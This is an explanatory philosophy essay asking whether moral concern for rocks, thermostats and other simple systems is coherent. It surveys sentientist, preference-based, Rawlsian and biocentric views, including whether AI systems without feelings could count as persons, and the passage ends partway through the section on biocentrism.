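# Whether moral concern for rocks and other simple systems is coherent

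## The question, and the argument that survival is good only for someone

Moral concern for a thing means counting what happens to it, for its own sake, when deciding what to do. Most people have such concern for other people, and many have it for dogs and mice. Some philosophers include plants, or every living thing, but hardly anyone includes rocks. Philosophers use the rock as the stock example of a thing that does not count, so much so that showing that a theory includes rocks can be taken as proof that the theory is wrong.

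The reasons for leaving rocks out of moral concern are harder to state than they seem. Dry sand can preserve a rock, and a hammer or a lava flow can destroy it. If a mouse's survival matters, it is fair to ask why a rock's does not, and whether "survival" means the same thing in both cases. The question also covers other simple systems, meaning physical things with little or no internal processing, such as atoms and thermostats. Much of the debate centers on a single argument, that resources and survival mean something only relative to a perspective. People have used this argument both to exclude rocks and to include them.

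A hiker kicks a rock off a path and chips it, a gardener pulls up a healthy plant and leaves it to dry out, and a child torments a mouse. Who is worse off because of each act?

The act is clearly bad for the mouse, whatever anybody else thinks of it. The plant is a less clear case. It was growing and now it will die, and people naturally say that pulling it up was bad for it, though few believe that it felt anything. Saying that something was bad for the rock sounds wrong in a way that saying it about the mouse or the plant does not. The rock has a different shape now, but it is hard to say what one would look at to find out whether it is worse off.

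An interest is something that makes things go better or worse for its holder, whether or not the holder wants it. A sailor who has never heard of vitamin C still has an interest in getting some. A preference is a state of a system that ranks outcomes and guides what the system does, though philosophers dispute whether behaviour alone is enough for one. Preferences can conflict with interests, as when a smoker wants to keep smoking. Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. The mouse presumably has it and the plant presumably does not, so if the plant has interests, they do not depend on feelings. A perspective is a system's standpoint, from which some things are good or bad for it. What it takes to have one is the most contested point in the subject.

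### Caring about a rock and caring about its owner

The kick may have been worse for someone other than the rock. If the rock marked the trail, the kick was worse for the next hiker. If it was sacred to people who live nearby, the kick was worse for them. Concern of this sort is indirect. It is concern for others who value a thing or depend on it, and the thing itself no longer matters to this kind of concern once those others have what they need.

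Immanuel Kant thought that even our duties about animals were indirect. The essay *Korsgaard on animals and ethics* quotes his discussion of a man who shoots his dog because it can no longer work. Kant wrote that the man does not fail in any duty to the dog, "for the dog cannot judge", but that he damages his own humanity, because a person who is cruel to animals grows hard towards people as well. Christine Korsgaard, a Harvard philosopher who otherwise works in Kant's tradition, rejects this. She thinks the man wrongs the dog, because the dog has desires and some things are good for it, and he sacrificed its good to his own interest.

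Kant's reasoning could in principle extend to rocks. Someone might claim that a child who smashes stones for fun will grow up to smash other things. This claim about child development is probably false, but it is coherent. Or suppose a woman promises a dying friend that she will look after a stone from his garden. She then has a duty concerning the stone, and she owes it to her friend. Neither example depends on a theory of what rocks are like.

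The difficult case is direct concern for the rock, the kind Korsgaard argues we owe a dog. Philosophers call anything we owe such concern a moral patient. Korsgaard's argument relies on some things being good for the dog, so anyone who wants to defend direct concern for a rock has to find something that is good for a rock, or else argue that a moral patient does not need a good of its own.

### Three things that "coherent" can mean

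People who call concern for rocks incoherent may be making quite different complaints.

Critics who call moral concern for rocks incoherent may mean that it contradicts itself. A person would contradict herself if she said, "I want to spare this rock the pain that it feels, and I know that it feels none." But there is no obvious contradiction in saying, "I want this rock to stay whole, for its own sake." To establish one, a critic would have to show that acting for the sake of a thing implies that things can go well or badly for it, and that the speaker denies this of the rock.

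Or they may mean that nothing justifies the concern. A man could believe that odd-numbered houses deserve protection and even-numbered ones do not, and he could apply this rule without error, even though nothing about odd-numbered houses gives him a reason to treat them differently. If concern for rocks is like this, it is consistent but arbitrary.

The remaining complaint is that moral concern for a rock does not tell anyone what to do. Suppose the hiker comes to believe that the rock matters morally. Should she put it back on the path? Should she move it out of the stream that is wearing it smooth, or is erosion a normal part of a rock's existence that does it no harm? Unless she has some idea of what makes things go better or worse for a rock, her new belief does not change how she should treat it.

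A view can pass one of these tests and fail another. The rule "never move a rock" is clear, but there may be no good reason to follow it. Someone might also have decent grounds for thinking that rocks have some good of their own without knowing what that good is. So showing that concern for rocks is consistent does little to support it, and the concern could be correct even if it is useless as a guide.

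### The argument from perspective

The argument about resources and survival goes as follows.

1. Nothing is a resource in itself. A thing is a resource for some system that can use it.
2. Using a thing means turning it to some end. Where the end is survival, calling the thing a resource assumes that surviving is good for the system.
3. Surviving is good only for a system that has a stake in it. Going on existing has no value merely as such.
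4. To have a stake in something is to have a perspective from which it is good or bad.
5. So a rock has an interest in surviving, and its surroundings contain resources for it, only if the rock has a perspective.

The opening claim is hard to deny. Coal lay in the ground for about three hundred million years before it was a resource to anybody. The philosopher Evan Thompson argues in *Living Ways of Sense Making* (2011) that a sugar molecule is likewise a nutrient only in relation to a living cell. He takes the idea from the biologist Francisco Varela, who held that even order exists only "relative to somebody or some being who takes such a stance towards it".

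Whether a thing's survival is good depends on whether anyone, including the thing itself, has a stake in it. A wine stain, for example, can last on a tablecloth for years. Some treatments preserve it and others remove it, so in a thin sense there are conditions under which the stain survives. Yet nobody supposes that the stain has anything to lose when the tablecloth is bleached.

The argument shows only that a rock has survival interests if it has a perspective. Nothing so far settles whether it has one, so people can accept the argument and still reach opposite conclusions.

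One view excludes rocks from moral concern because they have no perspective. Thompson offers a reason to think they have none, drawn from the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon. A soap bubble has an inside, but it does not produce the film that encloses it. A crystal grows at its surface, and what lies behind the surface takes no further part in making the crystal what it is. Neither has what Simondon calls a "genuine interiority". A living cell does, because processes inside it continually build the boundary that keeps it distinct from its surroundings. If a perspective must belong to some inner activity, a crystal cannot have one. This physical difference between cells and crystals does not by itself show that a cell has a perspective. Thompson has argued that the interiority of living things is a precursor of the interiority of consciousness, but a precursor of consciousness can fall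 well short of consciousness.

On the other view, everything that persists has a minimal perspective, so rocks have interests, though very unusual ones. A rock would have an interest in avoiding hammers and volcanoes but none in food, warmth or company, and it could go ten thousand years without needing anything. A defender of this view can add that people are bad at recognizing interests unlike their own. That may well be true, and it is a fair reply to the objection that a rock's interests would be too strange to exist, but it gives no positive reason to think they do exist.

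The argument from perspective cannot settle the question by itself for either side. People who argue that a rock has no interests because sunlight is no resource to it are assuming that the rock has no use for anything, which is the point in dispute. If their opponents reply that resources are relative and that a rock's standpoint is as good as ours, they are assuming that a rock has a standpoint. Both sides need to explain what a perspective is and why value should depend on one.

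### Korsgaard on having a good

Korsgaard has worked out such an account in detail. In the manuscript of her current book, *Selections from The Natural History of the Good* (2025), she distinguishes three ways of calling something good. It may be good of its kind, as a sharp pair of scissors is, good for someone, or "just-plain-good", meaning good without qualification. Twentieth-century philosophers disagreed about which of these uses to keep. G. E. Moore wanted to discard "good for someone" as unintelligible, while Peter Geach held that "good" on its own is always short for "a good so-and-so".

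Korsgaard accepts all three and treats one as the basis of the other two. She argues that everything good is good for someone, and that this is why it is good. Goodness is therefore a relation between a thing and someone it is good for.

Korsgaard argues that without a user, a hammer cannot be good at anything, even driving nails. A good hammer must be heavy enough to drive the nail but light enough for a person to swing with some precision, and the second requirement makes no sense without the person. She argues that the same is true of the heavy, flat head. It is a virtue only for a creature with arms and hands, and the hammer does not work at all for a fish.

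Korsgaard calls this kind of value "tethered" in her *Reply to MacLean, Schapiro, and Wallace*, which answers critics of her book *Fellow Creatures*. She writes that "everything that is good must be good-for someone", and that whatever is important must be important to someone. A review of *Fellow Creatures* explains that coffee matters because it matters to humans, and acorns matter because they matter to squirrels, but there is no further fact about whether either matters independently of anyone.

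The argument therefore depends on what it takes to be a "someone", and Korsgaard turns to Aristotle for an answer. She begins with things that have functions. In a lecture handout, *The Human Good*, she explains that whatever tends to keep such a thing able to do its job is good for it in a sense she calls functional. Her example is a radio, whose function is roughly to pick up electromagnetic waves and make them audible. A dry shelf is good for a radio in this sense. Living organisms are harder to account for, because nobody made them to do a job. Aristotle's reply, as she reports it, is that we can regard an organism as having the function of maintaining its own form, since it constantly wears out and uses food to rebuild itself.

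The mouse and the radio both have conditions that keep them in working order, but only the mouse acts. In her *Precis of Fellow Creatures* (2022), Korsgaard says that final goods, the ends for which creatures act, entered the world when animals evolved. A radio on a damp shelf stays where it is, while a hungry mouse looks for food and so takes what is functionally good for it as the goal of its action. Korsgaard answers the worry that biology has no room for such functions by saying that the function exists from the organism's own point of view, which arose as the conscious self evolved.

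The 2025 manuscript says that the good came into existence with life, but the *Precis* ties the organism's point of view to the conscious self, which must have appeared long after the first living things. One way to reconcile the two is to say that functional goods came with life and final goods with animals. But if an organism's function exists only from its own point of view, and a plant like the gardener's has no conscious self, it is unclear how the plant can have even a functional good. The 2025 text says that "someone" means "at least primarily" a human being or an animal, which leaves open whether a plant counts. On either reading, the rock has no good, because it is not alive, does not rebuild itself, and pursues nothing.

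The fact that something is good for a creature does not by itself give anyone else a reason to act. Korsgaard points out that a steely heart and a steady aim are good for an aspiring assassin, but we need not help him acquire them. What is good for someone has a claim on us only when we take it up as agents, who have to decide which ends are worth pursuing. She thinks we ordinarily have moral reasons to promote the good of other people and other animals, within limits set by what is right. So on her account moral concern requires a perspective, but it takes a further argument to get from "this is good for that creature" to "I should bring it about".

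Korsgaard's view also makes it hard to weigh the interests of rocks against those of animals, if rocks have perspectives. If all importance is importance to someone, there is no neutral standpoint from which to rank the creatures to whom things matter. Korsgaard concludes that it does not really make sense to say that people are more important than other animals. It is similarly unclear what it could mean to say that a rock's interests are real but tiny and that a mouse's suffering outweighs them, because that comparison requires a scale that belongs to nobody in particular. One also could not add up the interests of all the pebbles on a beach, since Korsgaard denies that it makes sense to aggregate goods across individuals. Anyone who accepts her view of value and also believes that rocks have perspectives will need some other way to set priorities.

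Part of her argument that value is tethered comes from Kant. We have no insight into values that exist apart from any creature, but we do know that some things are good or bad for us, so we have to start there. This argument is about what we can know, so it gives a reason not to rely on untethered values but does not prove that they do not exist.

Korsgaard herself raises a difficulty in *On Having a Good* (2014). She describes two worlds with entirely different inhabitants, one full of happy people and animals and the other full of miserable ones. Most of us think the happy world is better, but no one lives in both worlds, so no one gains by the difference. If the intuition is sound, one state of affairs can be better than another without being better for anyone. A defender of moral concern for rocks might hope to build on this, but the happy world is still better because of how lives go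 for those who live them. The defender would have to hold that a universe containing only rocks could be better or worse than another such universe, and the example does not support that claim.

Moore held that things could be good without being good for anybody. If Korsgaard is right, he was wrong, but it is hard to believe that he was contradicting himself. The same goes for someone who wants the rock to stay whole for its own sake. Korsgaard's account, if correct, supports the charge that this attitude is unjustified, but not the charge that it is nonsensical.

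### The oil and the engine

The weakest point in the argument is the move from having a stake to having a perspective. Oil is good for an engine whether or not anyone is watching, because without it metal grinds on metal and the engine seizes up. This is the kind of relative fact that the argument starts from, since oil is good for an engine but not for a bicycle bell. Yet few people would say that the engine has a perspective. Korsgaard gives a similar example, in which cleaning the filter is good for an air conditioner, and she treats it as merely analogous to being good for someone.

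So something can be good relative to an end without being good relative to a perspective, as in the case of the engine. If a stake in survival requires only an end that survival serves, then the argument from perspective does not establish its conclusion. It would show only that a rock needs an end before it can have an interest in surviving, which is a much easier condition to meet. An observer can assign almost anything an as-if goal, meaning a goal that fits its behaviour. For example, one could say that a boulder's goal is to reach the bottom of the valley, and nothing the boulder does will disprove this.

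The natural reply, suggested by Korsgaard's hammer, is that the engine's end comes from its owner. A driver wants the engine to run, so oil is good for it. If a sculptor buys it and wants it rusted solid for an exhibition, oil becomes bad for it, considered as a sculpture, although nothing inside the engine has changed. Its good depends on its owner's purposes, so our concern for it is really concern for the owner. Poison, however, is bad for a mouse even if the householder wants the mouse dead.

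This reply seems right, and it explains why a rock does not acquire interests when someone uses it as a doorstop. The doorstop's end belongs to the person who wants the door open. But the reply changes the argument. The premise is now that the end must be the system's own, and a defender of the argument still has to show that only a system with a perspective can have an end of its own. The plant is a possible counterexample. Uprooting a weed is bad for the weed even though the gardener wants it gone, so the weed's good does not seem to come from the gardener's purposes in the way that the engine's comes from the driver's. If the weed has no perspective, then a system can have ends of its own that are not ends from any point of view. One could reply that the weed does have a perspective, because it is alive, or that talk of its good is a figure of speech, no better founded than talk of the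 air conditioner's.

The argument from perspective works only in its strong form, which holds that value depends on a perspective and that having a goal is not enough. This excludes rocks if they have no perspective. Anyone who wants to include them has to show that they have one or deny that a moral patient needs a perspective. Naming a goal that a rock's behaviour happens to fit is not enough.

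### Four positions

Philosophers have taken four main positions on these choices. The first is that only beings with feelings have interests, so the mouse counts but the plant and the rock do not (Peter Singer's example of a thing without interests is a stone). The second is that every living thing has interests because it works to keep itself in existence, so the plant counts too, but the rock still does not. The third is that even the simplest systems have faint interests, so a rock may count for something, though perhaps very little. The fourth is that we can owe a rock concern even if it has no interests, which means giving up Korsgaard's claim that whatever is good is good for someone.

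## The view that only beings with feelings have interests

In *Animal Liberation* (1975), Singer argues that a schoolboy who kicks a stone along the road does nothing against its interests, because a stone cannot suffer and so has no interests. A mouse does have an interest in not being kicked, because it would suffer. Singer's general rule, quoted by David Chalmers in *Reality+* (2022), is that when a being can neither suffer nor enjoy anything, "there is nothing to be taken into account".

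Philosophers call this view sentientism. In *Boundaries of Consideration*, Godfrey-Smith (2023) defines it as the claim that all and only sentient systems deserve moral concern. The word "only" excludes rocks. Part of the view's appeal is that the boundary can move with the evidence. If biologists showed that insects feel pain, a sentientist would have to extend moral concern to them.

Joel Feinberg, an American legal philosopher, reached a similar conclusion in 1974 by asking who can have rights. He thought it absurd to say that rocks have rights, and he thought that calling them unworthy of rights makes no sense either. His reason was the interest principle, which holds that only things with interests can have rights, because others must be able to represent and benefit a holder of rights, and both require interests. A lawyer could represent a chair only if the chair had something at stake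 in whether people sat on it. Feinberg held that interests must come from wishes, drives, aims or strivings of some kind, and that mere things have none.

Feinberg's list is broader than Singer's, since a creature can have a drive without feeling it. Kenneth Goodpaster later used this breadth to argue, against Feinberg, that plants have interests too. But on both Feinberg's and Singer's accounts, a rock has nothing that could give it an interest.

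The sentientist's reasoning goes like this.

1. A thing deserves moral concern only if it has interests.
2. It has interests only if its existence can go better or worse for it.
3. Its existence can go better or worse for it only if it can have experiences that feel good or bad.
4. A rock cannot have such experiences.
5. So a rock does not deserve moral concern.

The second step is close to a definition. Andrew Lee, in *Consciousness Makes Things Matter*, explains welfare through ordinary questions, such as whether someone is doing well or badly and what we want for a person we care about. The third step is the controversial one. It relies on the argument from perspective, but sentientists add the claim that only feelings can supply a perspective. They need to defend this claim separately, because someone who thinks that a living cell has a perspective could accept the original argument and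 reject the added claim.

Sentientists could say that all interests are interests in having certain experiences, so a thing without experiences has no interests. Smithies, in *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*, rejects this defence because of Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives its users any experiences they like. Suppose one woman has a loving family and another floats in a tank while the machine gives her identical experiences. Many philosophers think the first woman has the better life. If they are right, having a loving family is good for her beyond how it feels. Sentientists then have to explain why something without feelings could not also have goods of that sort.

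Smithies builds his explanation on an idea of Peter Railton's. In 1986 Railton wrote that whatever is good for a person must be something he would find at least somewhat attractive if he were rational and aware of it. Otherwise something could be good for him yet not appeal to him at all under those conditions, which seems absurd. Smithies calls this requirement the Resonance Constraint. Railton also thought that nothing would be good or bad in a universe that contained only stones, "for nothing matters to stones".

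This improves on the bare claim that stones cannot suffer, because it explains why suffering is relevant. The woman's family can be good for her in ways she never feels, but only because she is the kind of being that cares about things. Railton's idea also partly explains what it means to have a perspective. On this reading, a being has a perspective if other things can matter to it. This leaves open whether anything can matter to a being that has no feelings.

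### "Too simple" is not a reason

Thermostats are a harder case than rocks. A thermostat compares the room's temperature with a setting and turns on the heat when the room gets too cold. In *Complexity is a cop-out*, the blogger jackmastermind asks whether it is wrong to leave the windows open in winter, since this frustrates what looks like the thermostat's goal. Most people would say a thermostat is too simple to worry about.

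People who call thermostats too simple to matter could mean that complexity itself makes a thing matter. A Rube Goldberg machine, which does a trivial job by a roundabout route, would then matter more than a switch that does the same job directly, and hardly anyone believes that. More plausibly, they mean that thermostats lack some other property that makes things matter and that only complex things have. They may be right, but then a thermostat's simplicity is only a sign that the property is missing, and they still have to say what the property is to explain why thermostats don't matter.

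Even if all the familiar moral patients share a property, that property may not be why they matter. jackmastermind imagines a man called Helmut who has only ever met people with blue eyes. When he meets a woman with brown eyes, he concludes that her welfare does not count, since everyone who counts has blue eyes. Helmut has found a real pattern among the people he knows, but he has no reason to think that eye colour made them matter.

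This objection is right, and it applies equally to anyone who dismisses a rock as "just a rock". Sentientists can at least name the property they think is relevant, and Railton's idea is an attempt to explain why it is. Defending a relevant property is harder for someone like the blogger, who leans towards illusionism, roughly the view that conscious experience as we usually conceive of it is an illusion. Most of us would defend the importance of pain by attending to a pain and saying that *this* is what matters. An illusionist cannot easily do that, and the blogger admits that it then becomes unclear why a survival instinct or a capacity for language should matter instead.

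### Preferences without feelings

Some philosophers think that sentientists are wrong about which property a moral patient must have. Mogensen's *Once More, Without Feeling* (2025) lists Neil Levy, Shelly Kagan, Gwen Bradford and Joshua Shepherd among those who doubt that a moral patient has to be conscious, and Mogensen suspects that their number is growing. Being conscious here means having any experience at all, whether or not it feels good or bad, so it is a weaker condition than sentience. According to Smithies, Bradford objects that nobody has a principled and plausible explanation of why consciousness should be necessary.

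Carl Shulman, who studies the future of AI, has a similar view. In an interview about advanced AI systems, he stressed that they might have desires and preferences, and played down the question of whether they would be conscious. He has also noted that people care about many things besides their own experiences, such as how their children fare and whether they will be remembered after they die.

This is a good objection to the view that only experiences are good for us. It is less clear that it supports the claim that beings without experiences have interests. A mother who hopes that her children will thrive after her death will never feel that hope fulfilled, but she feels something when she thinks about it now. A sentientist can say that the hope counts because of that feeling.

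Counting preferences that nobody feels could also give interests to far too many things. A short program that prints prime numbers could be described as wanting to print as many primes as possible and nothing else, yet nobody thinks we wrong it by making it print a 9. François Kammerer, a philosopher who wants to base ethics on desire rather than sentience, suggests that desires come in degrees. At one end, a creature values or disvalues some state of affairs that it can roughly sense, which on some accounts even bacteria do. At the other end, a person wants something to thrive in its own way and also wants to keep wanting this. Kammerer thinks that desires of the second kind matter more. But ranking a person's desires above a bacterium's doesn't settle where desires stop mattering, so even a thermostat might have desires that matter slightly.

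The forum post *Why only conscious preferences matter* grants that plants and thermostats have preferences but argues that those preferences have zero strength. On this account, the strength of a preference depends on how much it grabs the attention of whoever has it. A person's preference for staying alive is strong because danger takes up all her attention. The post combines this with Michael Graziano's theory of consciousness, on which awareness is the brain's simplified model of its own attention. A thermostat cannot attend to anything, so its preference for 20 degrees gets no weight.

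One commenter objected that plants seem to weigh preferences without attention, since they tolerate drier soil if there is enough light. Another asked about an AI system that could work on many problems at once and never needed to focus. It would be odd if our preferences mattered only because our minds are too limited to work that way. The author conceded to the first commenter that the idea was incomplete and perhaps wrong. It seems to confuse how human brains handle strong preferences with what it is for a preference to be strong.

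A better reason for discounting a thermostat's preferences comes from a thought experiment Warren Quinn published in 1993. Quinn imagined a man with a disposition to turn on any radio he sees that is off. The man does not want to hear music or news, takes no pleasure in turning radios on, and does not believe any good will come of it. His disposition explains why he reaches for the switch, but Quinn thought it gave him no reason to do so.

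Radio man behaves towards radios much as a thermostat behaves towards cold rooms. He detects a condition and changes it. It is hard to believe that he is better off for every radio he turns on, even though he is a human being and has plenty of other interests. If a bare disposition to bring something about does not create an interest in him, it presumably does not create one in a thermostat. This answers the objection about complexity, because we could make the disposition as elaborate as we liked, with maps of every radio in the city and a schedule for visiting them, and it would be just as pointless. (Whether a thermostat even has preferences, as opposed to as-if goals, is a separate question.)

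Philosophers disagree about what radio man is missing. Quinn thought it was a belief that turning on radios leads to something good. Smithies thinks it is a disposition to feel pleasure at the thought of turning them on. Mogensen thinks either would do. If Smithies is right, only beings with feelings have reasons of the relevant kind. If Quinn or Mogensen is right, a being that felt nothing could still have reasons to act, as long as it could judge some things to be worth doing. Thermostats and rocks don't have feelings or make such judgments.

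### Mogensen's Artemis

Mogensen asks us to imagine such a being, Artemis, who might be an alien or a robot. She reflects on what to do, judges what is worthwhile, and acts on her judgments, which are coherent and reasonably accurate. She is good at finding out the facts that bear on her choices, and nobody has manipulated her into her values. Mogensen takes these conditions to be enough for autonomy, or self-government, though he does not claim that every autonomous being must meet all of them.

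Nothing in this description implies that Artemis has emotions, moods, pleasures or pains. Mogensen argues that if she lacks them, she has no interests. Most of the main theories of welfare seem to require such states. Theories that equate welfare with pleasure or happiness obviously do. Other theories equate it with getting what one wants, and Mogensen thinks the relevant kind of wanting involves some warmth towards the thing wanted. The requirement is less clear in theories on which certain things are good for us whatever our attitudes, but many of the goods they list, such as loving relationships, also involve emotions.

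He also adapts an example from Dale Dorsey. Stan is a successful lawyer who knows what small-town life is like and sincerely believes that his life would go best in a small town near his family. But the city energizes him, and whenever he visits the small town he becomes glum and has trouble getting out of bed. Mogensen thinks Stan is wrong about what would be good for him. Judging that something is good for you does not make it so if it does not appeal to you emotionally, and nothing appeals to Artemis emotionally.

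Mogensen agrees with Singer about which beings have interests, but he disagrees with the first step of the sentientist's reasoning because he thinks Artemis deserves moral concern anyway.

Mogensen's main argument is that we owe other people some things that have little to do with their welfare. Suppose a woman shares a house with a vegan and secretly adds a little meat to his lentil stew because she thinks he needs the protein. Even if she is right, she wrongs him by overriding his decision, whether he avoids meat for his own benefit or because he thinks eating it is immoral. Similarly, killing a person painlessly against her wishes seems about as wrong when she is depressed as when she is happy, though she loses much less in the first case. If respect for autonomy is separate from concern for welfare, a being with autonomy but no welfare could have a claim to that respect. Mogensen adds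 that it would surely be wrong to kill any number of beings like Artemis to give a hamster a huckleberry.

The step from human beings to Artemis is open to doubt. All the autonomous people we know also have feelings, and perhaps we respect their choices because they care how things turn out. The vegan, for example, would presumably be upset to learn about the stew. One could hold that autonomy matters only in beings that are also conscious. Mogensen considers this view and worries that it resembles a prejudice, because interference with one being would matter while the same interference with another would not. People who hold the view will deny that the interference is the same, because they think overriding a choice is a different kind of act when nobody minds.

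Mogensen also leaves open whether a being could be autonomous without being conscious. An autonomous agent needs rational beliefs about the world, and he is inclined to think that rational belief depends on conscious experience. One of his examples is blindsight, in which brain damage leaves people unaware of objects in part of their visual field, although they can reliably guess that something is there when prompted. Intuitively, such a patient is not justified in believing there is an object in front of her, because she does not experience it. If this holds for perception in general, almost any autonomous agent would have to be conscious. Artemis would then have experiences, but none that felt good or bad.

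A thermostat falls far short of Mogensen's conditions for autonomy because it has no view about what the temperature ought to be. A homeowner who changes the setting from 20 degrees to 17 does not override a decision the thermostat has made. A rock has even less to interfere with. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so failing them does not prove that a thermostat lacks autonomy, but it is hard to see what else in a thermostat there would be to respect.

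### Persons without sentience

In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) use a similar argument to reach a more ambitious conclusion, that an AI system with no experience of any kind could in principle be a person with the same moral standing as a human being. They start with the political philosopher John Rawls, who wanted principles of justice that citizens with very different religions and philosophies could all accept. For this purpose, Rawls defined persons by two "moral powers". One is the ability to have a sense of justice, and the other is the ability to have a conception of the good.

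A sense of justice involves understanding fair terms of cooperation, applying them to cases, and acting *from* them. The last part is the most demanding, because Rawls wanted to rule out citizens who obey the rules while it suits them and break them once they gain the upper hand. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that a being can meet this requirement without an inner life, since what matters for Rawls is how reliable the commitment is. A citizen who would stick to fair terms even when cheating would benefit her has what a stable society needs, whatever her inner experience. We cannot directly verify other people's motives, and Kant doubted that we can be certain even of our own.

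For Rawls, a conception of the good is a person's view of what is worth pursuing in her life, together with her attachments to other people. She has to be able to form, revise and act on this view, but it need not be about feelings. An artist might devote herself to her work without caring whether it makes her happy, and Rawls would accept her conception of the good like any other.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar consider the objection that an AI system without feelings could not have a good of its own, just as a spreadsheet is not better off when it calculates a profit instead of a loss. They answer that this assumes a disputed theory of welfare. Reasonable citizens disagree about whether all welfare involves feeling, so a definition of persons meant to be acceptable to all of them cannot depend on either view.

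A related objection, also based on the Resonance Constraint, is that an AI system without feelings would be unmoved by whatever it pursued. The authors have several replies, including that some philosophers reject the constraint and that others interpret it as a fit between a good and the agent's values, which might not require feelings. Their most interesting reply, about authority, is that worries about alienation come from a dislike of paternalism. Philosophers should not tell people that something is good for them if those people see no value in it. If an agent can explain what it values and why, they argue, it would be perverse to use the same worry to tell it that none of this can be good for it because it lacks feelings.

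That reply works well against someone who accepts that the system is an agent whose opinion deserves respect, but Smithies would not accept this. He doubts that the system has a good at all, so he is not overruling its view of its own good. Typing "I would like to make a profit" into a spreadsheet cell does not give the spreadsheet authority over anything. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar would say that a spreadsheet lacks the two powers, and they are right, but the point about paternalism then applies only if having those powers establishes that a system's ends are its own.

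The two powers are demanding. A person must keep them over time, which requires memory and stable commitments, and the authors are not sure that something could be a person for just a few minutes. They do not believe that current AI systems have the powers or that future ones will develop them by accident. A thermostat has no attachments and cannot reconsider its setting. The authors also explain why the powers matter, as they must to meet the objection about complexity. People who cooperate owe each other justifications for what they do. A being with no conception of the good, such as a rock, has no ends that others could help or hinder, so nobody needs to justify anything to it.

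Still, the Rawlsian definition is not enough to show that rocks don't matter morally. Rawls meant it to settle who counts as a full member of society, and he thought we owe animals compassion even though they fall outside it. A mouse, for example, has no sense of justice. If a mouse can matter without the two powers, then lacking them does not rule out that a rock matters in some lesser way.

### Vulcans and zombies

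Chalmers agrees with Singer that rocks and thermostats do not count morally, but he thinks any conscious being has at least a minimal claim to moral concern, even if it cannot feel pleasure or pain. If a being is not conscious, he argues, nothing can be good or bad for it "from its own perspective", so it is natural to conclude that it does not matter morally. This is the argument from perspective, with consciousness replacing the feelings in Singer's version.

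To support the claim that consciousness matters, Chalmers imagines philosophical zombies, beings almost exactly like humans but with no experience. In his example, a runaway trolley will kill one conscious human unless you divert it towards five zombies. Most people he has polled would divert it. When the choice is between one conscious chicken and a planet of zombies, people are less sure, and Chalmers himself is unsure.

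Chalmers then imagines a philosophical Vulcan, named after Mr. Spock's species in *Star Trek*. The Vulcan sees, hears and thinks about complicated matters but has never felt pleasure, pain or any emotion. It might still want to advance science or help those around it. Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan to save an hour on the way to work, even a more extreme Vulcan that does not care whether it lives or dies. If he is right, Singer's criterion excludes some beings that deserve moral concern.

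Smithies does not trust these intuitions, because it would also be monstrous to destroy a rainforest or a great painting to save an hour, and neither is a moral patient. Perhaps we recoil from killing Vulcans because other beings would value them. Mogensen answers that killing Vulcans for the sake of a hamster's treat still seems wrong even if we stipulate that nobody with feelings values them. This seems a fair answer, although it is doubtful how well anyone can set aside Vulcans' resemblance to human beings.

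Smithies has a second argument that relies less on intuition. He and Chalmers both believe that zombies are not moral patients, and Smithies argues that the Resonance Constraint explains why. A being has interests only if it has desires or similar attitudes that give it reasons to act, and the case of radio man suggests that a disposition to pursue something is not enough to provide such reasons. If they require a disposition to feel pleasure, then zombies have no interests, because they feel nothing, and Vulcans have none either, because they feel no pleasure.

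Chalmers could say instead that Vulcans have interests because they pursue goals. But a zombie can pursue the same goals in the same way, so zombies would have interests too, and consciousness would no longer be necessary for having interests. Yet an explanation that excludes zombies also excludes Vulcans, which leaves Chalmers with a dilemma.

Chalmers could reply that consciousness is good in itself, so every conscious being has something to lose. Smithies answers that a thing can be valuable without being good for anyone. Experience may make the universe more wonderful without benefiting the creature that has it. He describes the Blob, an imaginary creature that drifts along the ocean floor. It sees red things and thinks "That is red", but it does not care whether red things are there or whether it goes on living. Nothing we could do with red things would help or harm it. Smithies concludes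 that Blobs, like plants and machines, can be damaged but not harmed.

The Blob is a serious problem for Chalmers. On his view, its consciousness gives it some claim to moral concern, but it is hard to say what that concern would involve. Mogensen describes an even simpler creature, a filter feeder fixed to the sea bed whose whole mental life is one low, muffled tone. He is not sure that it matters any more than an unconscious organism growing beside it, and he suspects that our intuitions about Vulcans come from their intelligence and agency rather than their consciousness. Chalmers can reply that creatures with very little consciousness matter very little, which he already says about ants. That reply makes his view easier to accept, but it doesn't explain what would be good for the Blob.

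Smithies's own view depends on the claim that only a disposition to feel pleasure can turn a motive into a reason. He argues that a belief that something is good cannot do this, because the belief needs reasons of its own and only passes on their support, whereas pleasure in a thing needs no further reason. Mogensen finds this unconvincing. A belief about what is worth doing might be supported by intuition or by what other people tell us, and it is not obvious why a belief with that support could not make an action sensible. A Vulcan who builds a hospital because she has good grounds to think that sick people deserve care seems, unlike radio man, to have a reason for what she does.

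One can also avoid the dilemma by rejecting both of the views that Smithies discusses most and holding that a moral patient must be conscious and must also have goals or values that it can act on. Vulcans with projects would then count, while zombies and Blobs would not. Luke Roelofs defends roughly this kind of view, on which only conscious states can rationally motivate action, but leaves open which conscious states can do so. Chalmers cannot accept it, because he thinks that consciousness is enough. Smithies also assumes that moral patients must have interests, which Mogensen denies. Without that assumption, even if the rest of Smithies's argument is right, it shows only that Vulcans lack interests, not that they do not matter.

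Chalmers and Smithies would disagree about a boulder if it had an endless, faint experience like the filter feeder's tone, neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Chalmers would have to grant the boulder some small claim to moral concern. Smithies would say that it still had no interests, because it would not care whether the tone continued or whether someone broke the boulder up.

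## The view that all living things have interests and rocks do not

Many environmental philosophers accept biocentrism, the view that every living thing has interests, with or without feelings, and so deserves some moral concern. This includes oak trees and bacteria but not rocks. Biocentrists think that pulling up the gardener's healthy plant was bad for the plant, while sentientists have to say it was not, since the plant felt nothing.

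Some theoretical biologists and philosophers of mind drew the same boundary while trying to explain how a living cell differs from other matter. They concluded that a cell has a perspective because some things are good or bad for it. Biocentrists could use this conclusion to argue that a plant has the perspective required by the argument from perspective, without claiming that it has feelings.

### Three criteria from environmental ethics

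Goodpaster opened the modern debate with a 1978 reply to Feinberg about what it takes for a thing to count morally. He argued that plants have interests because they need light and water and grow in ways that secure both. His criterion was simply being alive, which excludes rocks.

Goodpaster also argued that feelings should not be the test. Pain presumably evolved to help animals avoid threats to their lives, which suggests that feeling serves something more basic. He admitted that this was only a suggestion, and it is a fairly weak one. Friendship may also have evolved because it helped our ancestors survive, but few people would conclude that survival matters and friendship does not.

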